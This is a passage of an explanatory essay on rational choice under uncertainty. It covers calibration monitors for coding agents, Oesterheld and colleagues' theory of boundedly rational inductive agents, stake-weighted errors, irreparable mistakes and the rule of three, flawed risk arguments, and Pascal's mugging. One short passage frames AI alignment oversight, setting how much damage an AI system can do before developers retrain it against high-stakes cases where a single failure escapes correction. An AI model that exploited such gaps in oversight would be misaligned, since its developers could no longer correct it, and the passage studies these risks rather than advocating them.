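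The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence would therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to accept than when to abandon an attempt. In text adventure games, however, Hathidara found some improvement within tasks, mainly in the first few steps.

A correction fitted to one agent's outcomes may not suit another. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested this with a separate program that monitors a coding agent and stops the run when it predicts success or failure with at least 95% confidence. For each of ten agents, Cao trained and calibrated the program on the other nine, using 4,989 recorded attempts in total.

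When one program predicted whether two agents it had never seen would succeed, its calibration gaps typically differed between the agents by only 2 percentage points for predicted successes and 4 for predicted failures. But two errors persisted in every check, even after an adjustment for each agent's overall success rate. The program overestimated its accuracy by about 14 points when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and by about 11 points when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Before the adjustment, its predictions of success for GPT-5 mini had an average confidence of 97% but were right 78% of the time.

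On a second set of tasks, the program's confidence never rose high enough for it to predict success for GPT-5 mini, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet Cao's test for persistence. The average over all agents would hide errors like these, so an operator who switches to a new agent should check the old correction against that agent's own outcomes.

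## Can rational choice be defined by whether estimates hold up?

So far, the rational choice has been the option with the highest expected utility, and outcomes have only been used to check the estimates. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, make that check part of the definition of rationality. Roughly, they call an agent rational if its results are at least as good as its estimates in the long run, and if it keeps rejecting a source's promises of something better only when that source's promises have failed.

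### Two problems for expected utility theory

Suppose an agent can either take a sure 0.6 or accept a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The standard theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so it implies only that the agent should work out the digit and bet if it is 1, which doesn't help an agent that can't do the calculation. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible if the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

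Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* why the agent can't just give a claim about a digit of pi a probability of one half. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability don't allow a claim to be less likely than something that implies it, so the agent would have to be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

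The second problem is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. No agent can both know what each option is worth here and always take the better one. If it is going to take the safe option, the risky one is worth 1 and is therefore better. If it is going to take the risky option, that option is worth 0, so the safe one is better.

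The offer simplifies an earlier problem by Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which a seller charges $1 for either of two boxes and has put $3 in each box he predicted the buyer would not buy. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the possibility that nobody could set up such an offer. The simplified version is easier to arrange for a computer program, because the risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so nobody has to pay out the 1. Oesterheld and colleagues call their example extreme and unrealistic, but in games between rational players, too, each player's best choice depends on what the others expect.

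### The definition

The theory describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns from them. In each round it sees a few options, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume there is any fact about this. The agent also states an estimate of its reward before receiving it.

The agent has a list of hypotheses, which are rules for making decisions. The list could contain, for example, every program that runs within a certain time limit. In each round, every hypothesis gives a recommended option and an estimate of the reward from choosing it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld compares the hypotheses to people advising a novice at chess, one of whom might recommend a knight move and promise a 60% chance of winning.

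The definition has two requirements. The first is that the agent doesn't overestimate. Its cumulative overestimation after T rounds is the running sum of its shortfalls:

L(T) = sum of (estimate − reward) over rounds 1 to T

For any positive margin, however small, the average L(T)/T must eventually fall below that margin and stay there.

The second requirement is called coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the option it recommends. The rounds that the agent counts as tests form the hypothesis's test set, and its record is

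record = sum of (reward − promise) over the rounds in the test set

The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record in the rounds where it does so falls without limit. Finitely many tests can lower the record by only a finite amount, so to cover a hypothesis it keeps rejecting, the agent has to keep testing it.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis on its list a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

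### Why the two requirements need each other

On its own, neither requirement restricts the agent's choices. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, but it would have to reject good hypotheses. An agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, because no promise can be higher, so it covers the whole list without testing anything. But it would overestimate unless it earned 1 every time.

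Suppose that in each round the agent can either bet on a new remote digit of pi or take a sure payment. The payment is 0.3 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the other half.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at zero forever, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the round.
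2. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the tests, and the record tends to rise. The agent must therefore stop rejecting this hypothesis too, and its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true of hypotheses promising 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
3. In the long run, then, the agent estimates at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. These average 0.55.
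4. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its rewards must also average at least 0.55. If it can't predict the digits, it can earn that much only by betting when the sure payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The agent ends up acting as if each digit had a probability of one half, though nobody gave it that probability.

The same reasoning applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least 0.5, and so must its average reward, which is possible only if it takes the safe option in almost every round. The agent never has to know what reward the risky option would have given.

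In a simpler theory without promises, where the agent follows whichever rule has earned the most per test, a rule could rank lower only because the agent tested it on worse problems. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One rule always picks the larger number, and the other picks the smaller number in even rounds. If the agent tests the first rule only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. Promises remove this bias because the agent compares what each rule earns with what it promised for that round. The first rule promises 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and it earns those amounts whenever it is tested.

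### An auction that meets the definition

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account of imaginary money. Each round, it bids the reward it promises, or its whole account if it can't afford that much. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent takes the option that bidder recommends, and the reward goes into the bidder's account. The winning bid is the agent's estimate. After each round, every hypothesis receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

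Take three hypotheses for the bets on pi. "High promise" recommends the bet and promises 0.9, "Even odds" recommends the bet and promises 0.49, and "Sure payment" recommends the payment and promises its exact value. Each starts with 1 and receives an allowance of 0.1/n after round n.

| Round | Sure payment offered | High promise bids | Sure payment bids | Even odds bids | Agent's choice | Estimate | Reward | Cumulative overestimation |
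|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.49 | Bet | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.49 | Payment | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.49 | Bet | 0.49 | 1 | 0.39 |

High promise wins the first round, pays 0.9 and gets nothing back. Its allowance raises the remaining 0.1 to 0.2, so it can't outbid the others in the second round. This correction can change the agent's next choice, unlike subtracting an average shortfall from every estimate, because the whole loss falls on the hypothesis that made the false promise.

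The accounts also show why the agent doesn't overestimate. All the money comes from the starting balances, the allowances and the rewards, and only winning bids take money out:

total in accounts = starting balances + allowances − cumulative overestimation

No account can go below zero, because no hypothesis bids more than it has and no reward is negative. The cumulative overestimation therefore can't exceed the starting balances plus the allowances. In this example, that limit is about 5.2 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.005 per round.

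This limit holds however unlucky the agent is. Bad luck drains the accounts of the winning hypotheses, which lowers their bids and therefore the agent's estimates. As a result, the agent's estimates are sometimes too low after a run of bad luck. A hypothesis that promised exactly 0.5 for the bet would only break even on average, and ordinary bad luck could leave it unable to afford its bid. One that promises 0.49 gains 0.01 per bet on average, so it can build up a reserve over time.

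Coverage follows from the allowance. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, it must have too little money to bid what it promises. Since its allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, it must have lost an unlimited amount on promises that failed.

The agent must keep testing even terrible hypotheses, but less and less often. Suppose one hypothesis always estimates a reward of 1, but following it always yields 0, while the highest competing bid is always 0.5. With the balances and allowance above, this hypothesis wins the first round and then must build up its balance from the allowance before it can win again. Its next three wins come at about rounds 84, 12,400 and 1.8 million.

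Running the auction takes little more time than running the hypotheses. The agent can start with a few and add others gradually, so the extra factor in its running time can grow as slowly as we like, but it can't disappear. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses on its list, one of them could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend something else and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1, and could never test it, because testing a hypothesis means doing what it recommends.

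### What a BRIA can count on

Suppose that in every round some option is sure to pay at least a certain amount, and that a hypothesis on the list can identify the option and calculate the amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward will, in the long run, be at least the average of those amounts. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that can safely refuse. If an option's payoff is random and a hypothesis can calculate its mean, the BRIA earns at least that mean on average. When all the options are lotteries of this kind, it learns to choose the one with the highest expected utility, although the definition doesn't require it to maximise anything.

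The same is true of payoffs that are fixed but unpredictable, like the digits of pi. These count as random with a given mean if no method that runs within a certain time limit can pick out in advance a set of rounds whose average payoff differs from that mean. The time limit has to be long enough to cover the agent's own calculations, or the agent might bet mainly in rounds when the digit is 0. The pi example assumes that the digits are unpredictable in this sense, which the authors knew of no proof for.

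The results for games are harder to interpret. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two BRIAs can end up cooperating almost all the time. They can also settle near any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, which here is 0.3.

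The proof relies on when the agents test hypotheses. Suppose both agents always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 80% of rounds, which alone contributes 0.56 to each agent's average reward. In the other rounds, they take turns testing hypotheses that promise more than 0.5, and the agent that isn't testing defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 then gets only 0.3 in every test, so its record keeps falling. The agent may therefore keep rejecting it, even though defecting would have earned 1 in the rounds when the other agent cooperated. The definition allows this because it doesn't require the tests to resemble the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

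So the theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the definition, but it doesn't show that agents built from auctions will cooperate. Oesterheld told AXRP that an agent would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because both always make the same choice and cooperating earns a higher reward. If the agents differ enough for one to defect while the other cooperates, cooperation can break down. In his experiments, which used simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

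### The comparison with regret minimisation

Many learning algorithms aim instead for low regret, which is how much less reward they earn than they would have by following the best single expert, or rule, throughout. The standard requirement is that average regret per round approaches zero. Unlike the definition of a BRIA, this requires specifying what reward the agent would have received from each option it didn't take.

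The Simplified Adversarial Offer makes low regret impossible for an agent that can't randomise. Suppose it takes the safe option in a share f of rounds, earning 0.5f per round on average. Always taking the safe option would have earned 0.5. Always taking the risky one would apparently have earned f, because it was worth 1 in exactly the rounds when the agent took the safe option. The agent's average regret is therefore

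max(0.5, f) − 0.5f

This is lowest when f is one half, where both the regret and the reward are 0.25. An agent that always takes the safe option has twice the regret and twice the reward.

An agent can achieve low regret if it can toss a coin that the predictor can't see. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always do this in practice, but they object to making rationality depend on it. Randomising also leaves another problem unsolved, which they illustrate with a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has predicted. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Then A gives a reward of 0.25 + 0.5p, and B gives 0.25p more.

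| Probability of taking A | A pays | B pays | Average reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always takes B and earns 0.25. A BRIA that chooses without randomising gets 0.75 whenever it takes A and 0.25 whenever it takes B, so it learns to take A.

Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem. Some would defend B because, once p is fixed, it never gives a lower reward than A. The choices of BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option by the reward the agent should expect on learning that it has chosen that option. If we change the example so that A and B always give the same reward once p is fixed, regret is zero whatever the agent does, so minimising regret gives it no reason to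 take A, even though always taking A triples its reward.

BRIAs can also draw on specialists, hypotheses that promise 0 in most rounds and bid only on the rare kind of problem they are good at. According to Oesterheld, ordinary regret minimisers generally learn only which expert is best overall.

### The comparison with logical induction

The auction resembles logical induction, an earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. A claim's probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader using an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. They show that the prices then converge, that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and that a claim that an unpredictable digit of pi has a given value gets a price close to that value's frequency.

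An agent might use these probabilities to calculate expected utilities, but it could get stuck, like the planner who never books the new hall. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and always takes the $5 because it believes taking the $10 would get it nothing. Bets on what would happen if it took the $10 are called off because it never does, so no trader can profit by correcting the price. If the agent were a BRIA, a hypothesis could recommend the $10 and promise its true value, and that promise would keep exceeding the agent's estimate until the agent took the $10.

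Testing is therefore more disruptive for decisions than for beliefs. A market can give an unproven trader a few cents and see whether it makes money, with almost no effect on prices, but an agent can test a hypothesis about what to do only by acting on it. The agent's choices also converge in a weaker sense than the market's prices do. A BRIA can keep making a given mistake forever, as long as the share of rounds in which it does so shrinks to zero.

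The auction is much faster, however, because it only has to find the highest bid. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016) combines its traders into one "supertrader" and has to find prices that this trader can't exploit. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor could be used to build a BRIA if the agent also randomised its choices.

### Limits and extensions

The guarantees apply only in the long run, which can be very long. For an infinite list, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) after round n. If the tenth hypothesis starts with nothing and the competing bid is always 0.5, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate enough to win. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would also meet the theory's conditions and would cut this to about 660 rounds. But it would let more bad hypotheses win, and would raise the limit on average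 overestimation after 10,000 rounds from 0.0016 to 0.033.

Bounded optimality, an alternative developed by Stuart Russell and others, defines a rational agent as one that runs the best program its machine can run. This definition doesn't require a long series of rounds, but finding the best program is generally hard, and the designer has to do it instead of the agent.

The theory also counts only the present reward. If a blue box gives a high reward today but causes low rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, a BRIA should still take it. Oesterheld has suggested that hypotheses could bid for the sum of present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A hypothesis with a good plan would then have to allow for the chance that another hypothesis outbids it halfway through and makes different choices.

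Letting bidders buy a whole plan creates other problems. Suppose a plan pays 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a coin toss after it starts, so it is worth 0.6 on average. If a rival can force the owner to sell for 0.65, it will do so only when the toss has set the payoff at 0.9. The owner therefore gets either 0.65 or 0.3, an average of 0.475, and a bidder with a plan worth only 0.5 can win the bidding at the start. If owners can refuse to sell, a bidder that became rich early could keep better bidders out.

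Another approach to prediction problems is to consider several models without giving them probabilities and choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can do this. It makes the choice that earns the most in Newcomb's problem. The agent is a proof of concept for simple problems in which one decision doesn't affect the next.

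The auction requires rewards to have a lower and an upper limit. If a reward could be negative, one bad test could take more than a hypothesis had in its account. If rewards had no upper limit, the reward a hypothesis promised could always exceed its account balance, so that it never won a test. Any problem with a known best and worst outcome can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but every round then counts equally in the average. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition while making a serious mistake in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, even if the most is at stake in those rounds.

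## Why does the same error matter more when the stakes are large?

If a planner overestimates an option by a fifth of the stake, choosing it can cost her up to 20p on a £1 stake and up to £200,000 on a £1 million stake. Expected utility already accounts for this by counting the larger loss as a million times worse. But the stake also affects how much a check is worth, whether an average will reveal the error, how long a record she needs, and how far she can trust a very small probability.

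### How much a check is worth

Checking an estimate before acting helps only if the result might change the choice:

value of a check = chance that it changes the choice × average gain when it does

Suppose the concert planner thinks there is an 80% chance that it rains on 20% of evenings and a 20% chance that it rains on 40%. Her estimates are 76 for the open air and 72.8 for the marquee, so she would book the open air. She could check the local weather records to learn which rate is right. If it is 20%, she keeps her choice and gains nothing, but if it is 40%, she switches to the marquee and gains 8 points. The records are therefore worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points, or 1.6% of the stake.

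If she values every extra pound equally, she should pay up to £16 for the records when the best and worst outcomes are £1,000 apart, and up to £16,000 when they are £1 million apart. A £400 search is worthwhile whenever the gap is more than £25,000.

This assumes all the outcomes grow together. If only the favoured option's estimated payoff grows, checking may be worth no more than before. Holden Karnofsky gave an example in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). People are trying to control the weather, which they estimate is worth far more than any other project, and someone suggests that their efforts do nothing. Karnofsky thought such estimates would rarely justify a costly investigation, even though this is when people most need one.

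Suppose weather control would be worth 1,000 points if it worked, it has a 10% chance of working, and the next best project is worth 10 points. Learning the truth first would let us switch to that project in the 90% of cases where weather control is useless, gaining 10 points each time, so the information is worth 9 points. It would still be worth 9 points if the promised payoff were a million. People who treat the estimate of 1,000 as certain would see no value in investigating, because they would assume that it could never change their choice.

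### Averages that hide the largest decision

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions. In 999 of them the stake is 1 and the estimate is exactly right. In the other, the stake is 1,000 and the estimate is too high by 500. There are two ways to average the errors:

plain average = (1/n) × sum of (error / stake) = 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005

stake-weighted average = sum of errors / sum of stakes = 500 / 1,999 ≈ 0.25

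The plain average treats the agent as almost perfect, though it overestimated the total at stake by a quarter.

Weighting by stake measures the right quantity but makes a shortfall much harder to detect. With unequal stakes, Hoeffding's 5% threshold for the sum of the shortfalls becomes √(½ ln 20 × sum of squared stakes), which is about 1,225 here. The large decision can fall short by at most 1,000, so even its worst possible outcome wouldn't exceed the threshold by itself. For this purpose, the 1,000 decisions are equivalent to only about four with equal stakes, since (sum of stakes)² / (sum of squared stakes) ≈ 4.

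Good forecasts of whether something will happen can also hide large errors about how much it will matter. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. This makes sense if, say, the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 9%, because it then falls by 1% on average.

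The difference is greatest when rare events have no typical size. Suppose an insurer correctly forecasts a 2% chance each year of a flood loss above £100 million. If large losses follow a power law with exponent α, those above a threshold average α/(α − 1) times the threshold. With an exponent of 1.15, which Taleb uses in one illustration, the average is 7.7 times the threshold, or about £770 million. The insurer should therefore expect to lose about £15 million a year from such floods, not the £2 million it would get by counting each as £100 million. It could check its estimate by comparing predicted and actual losses in pounds, but it would need a record that included some of the worst floods. Because such a check is possible, Taleb goes too far in dismissing calibration as an academic exercise outside simple bets.

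### Long-run guarantees and irreparable mistakes

A guarantee about the long-run average, such as the ban on overestimation for boundedly rational inductive agents, permits infinitely many large errors. Suppose an agent overestimates by the whole stake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is exactly right in every other round. After a million rounds it has made 1,000 of these errors, but its average overestimation is only 0.001 of the stake and still falling. If stakes can grow, the errors can grow too. Suppose an agent loses 1 in round 10, 2 in round 100, 3 in round 1,000 and so on. After a million rounds, its average loss is only 0.000021 per round.

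Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning theory relies on averages of this kind and so assumes that no single mistake is too serious. They study an agent whose mistakes can be irreparable. Its payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe then, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. With a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds, the average risk looks small, but the agent has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving them all. To keep the total risk to 1%, it would need an average risk of about one in a million per round.

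Such an agent can't learn by trying everything, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor what to do. They assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even then, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But they give a method for cases where the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. As the planned number of rounds grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar idea, in which the agent acts alone in situations close to those it has asked about and asks for help in unfamiliar ones, but neither method protects an agent from a reckless mentor.

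### What a clean record shows

Without a mentor, the agent may have only its own record, and the record may contain no disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is p on each of n independent occasions. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate after 300 decisions without a disaster is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No surgeon had reported a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the absence of reports was compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

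The number of disaster-free decisions an agent needs on record grows in proportion to the possible loss. If a disaster loses 1,000 times what an ordinary success gains, the policy loses on average whenever disasters occur more than about once in 1,000 decisions. The agent needs about 3,000 decisions without a disaster to bring the upper bound on the disaster rate down to that level. If the true rate is 1 in 500, the policy loses on average but still has a 55% chance of going 300 decisions without a disaster.

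Using an upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe what happened when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. She was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. With that figure, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, her chance of having the disorder is below 2%. Assuming the highest false-positive rate within the bound is cautious about the test, but it risks underestimating the chance that she is ill.

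Calculating expected utility requires averaging all the false-positive rates she might face, weighted by their probabilities. Winkler and colleagues used medical advice to set a prior and got an average rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that she had the disorder. When the record contains no events, the answer depends heavily on the prior. In another of their examples, 167 patients received a new drug and none had a serious reaction. Several priors that statisticians regard as neutral gave upper limits for the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

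Drug regulators face the opposite problem when a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance is for companies to apply the rule of three to the earlier trials, which can make the side effect look more common than it is.

AI alignment researchers call a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. If one decision can do at most ρ damage, and an AI system makes k decisions before its developers can retrain it, the system can do at most ρ × k damage between an error and its correction. If that is small compared with everything at stake, the developers can let failures happen and learn from them. In a high-stakes setting, the first failure they observe may be the one they needed to prevent. Low stakes don't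 guarantee safety, since thousands of small harms can add up if nobody recognises them as harms.

### When a flaw is likelier than the calculated risk

For some disasters, such as a physics experiment destroying the Earth, no useful record is possible and people have to rely on calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, that figure assumes their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument:

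P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw, and the risk if it is flawed is 10⁻⁴. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total risk is about 100 times the calculated risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 1 to about 101. Ord and colleagues use a risk of 10⁻³ if the argument is flawed, which gives a total risk of just over one in a million.

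The same correction hardly matters for a house fire, or for a calculated risk of 10%. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw might equally well mean the true risk is lower, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher.

Error rates in other fields offer a rough check on whether a 10⁻³ chance of a flaw is reasonable. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Risk analysis is a different kind of work, so analysts may make mistakes more or less often.

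Before an American particle collider started up, physicists calculated that the risk of it turning the Earth into a strange form of matter was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, and even a 10⁻⁴ chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although anyone able to make the argument must live on a planet that has survived. Their repaired version gave a lower limit, 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw had not concealed a large risk. In 1954, by contrast, American weapon designers left out the contribution of lithium-7 to a nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8.

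The least certain number in the formula is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They admit that nobody knows the actual probability, and conclude that the safety report should not be the last word. Someone who puts it at one in a million would be satisfied with the report, and the formula gives no way to settle the disagreement.

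Independent arguments reduce the dependence on that guess. If a second argument for the 10⁻⁹ figure also has a 10⁻³ chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the example then falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The CERN report took a similar approach to black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, and that if they did not, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. However, a second argument adds little if it relies on the same mistaken theory as the first, because both can fail together.

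### Pascal's mugging

An action with a tiny chance of success can also have the highest expected utility, if the promised reward is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, or 1 unit of utility. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 10¹⁸ extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at 10⁻¹⁶, so the offer has an expected utility of 100, and he hands over the wallet. The problem doesn't depend on magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future.

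Allowing for flawed arguments seems to make Pascal's problem worse, because if his reasons for distrusting the mugger have a one-in-a-million chance of being unsound, perhaps his probability should be much higher than 10⁻¹⁶. Critics of Ord and colleagues' method raised a different objection, that it would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this would cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues replied that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel. Their reply is useful here too, because if Pascal is badly mistaken about how the world works, keeping the wallet might bring him the 10¹⁸ days. The cancellation has to be almost perfect, though, because a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ between the two probabilities is worth as much as the wallet.

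Karnofsky proposed shrinking the estimate towards a prior instead. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a claimed value of X whose error also has a standard deviation of X shrinks to

X / (X² + 1)

A promise of 10¹⁸ is then worth only about 10⁻¹⁸. Karnofsky contrasts this with assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless. Even that much scepticism leaves a value of 0.0001 × X for a promise of X, and a mugger can make X as large as he likes.

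The result of any shrinkage depends on the prior, and Toby Ord replied to the essay that a normal or log-normal prior doesn't suit the mugger's case. As the promised amount X grows, the promise is worth less only if the probability that it is true falls faster than 1/X. If the probability falls as 1/X², the promise is worth 1/X. If it falls as 1/√X, the promise is worth √X, and the mugger can still win by promising more.

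### Planning for one's own mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend asks Pascal to decide in advance how to treat muggers, knowing that he may misjudge their honesty. In a simple model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he guesses at random between the two figures, and the true chance averages 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger offers a reward with an expected value of 1.5, by Pascal's estimate, in exchange for a wallet worth 1.

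| Pascal's estimate | Promised reward | Average true value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 | Refuse |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 7,500 | Accept |

Pascal should refuse the mugger who seems more honest and accept the offer from the one who seems less honest. If Pascal's estimate of the probability that a mugger will keep his promise is surprisingly low, it is probably too low, and that mugger has already made up for the low estimate by promising more.

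In Russell's second model, Pascal is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given number of powers of ten. His errors cancel out in the exponent, but his average estimate of the probability is too high. If the true figure is 10⁻¹⁵ and his estimates are 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ equally often, they average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is a reason to expect people to overestimate the value of long shots even if they are as likely to guess too low as too high.

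Russell supposes that the true exponents vary around −16 with a standard deviation of 2, while Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of 3. He reports that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, enough to refuse an offer that promises 100 times the wallet's value. The model as stated gives a different answer. Shrinking the exponent towards −16 gives a mean of m = −14.8 and a variance of s² = 2.8, and the average probability is then

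10^(m + 1.15 × s²) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹²

A typical true probability is about 600 times lower than Pascal's estimate, but the average is higher than his estimate because a few muggers are far more likely to be honest than the rest. If the two standard deviations are 1 and 2 instead, the average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so he should divide his estimate by about 190. Allowing for errors can therefore raise or lower the value of a long shot, depending on how unsure the agent was beforehand.

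Russell's main conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 225. With any finite discount, the agent will still accept a large enough promise, so planning for mistakes doesn't remove the theoretical problem. It can still matter when no one is trying to exploit the agent, as when a donor compares well-understood mosquito nets with a speculative project that might help far more people.

### When losing is what a good policy predicts

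An agent that has included the chance of error in its probabilities needs no extra penalty for large stakes. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects that this treats a probability based on doubtful reasoning the same as an equal probability based on solid reasoning, when an agent should be more hesitant to act on the doubtful one. Expected utility gives a reason to hesitate only if the agent can wait and investigate, because a probability based on doubtful reasoning is more likely to change under scrutiny.

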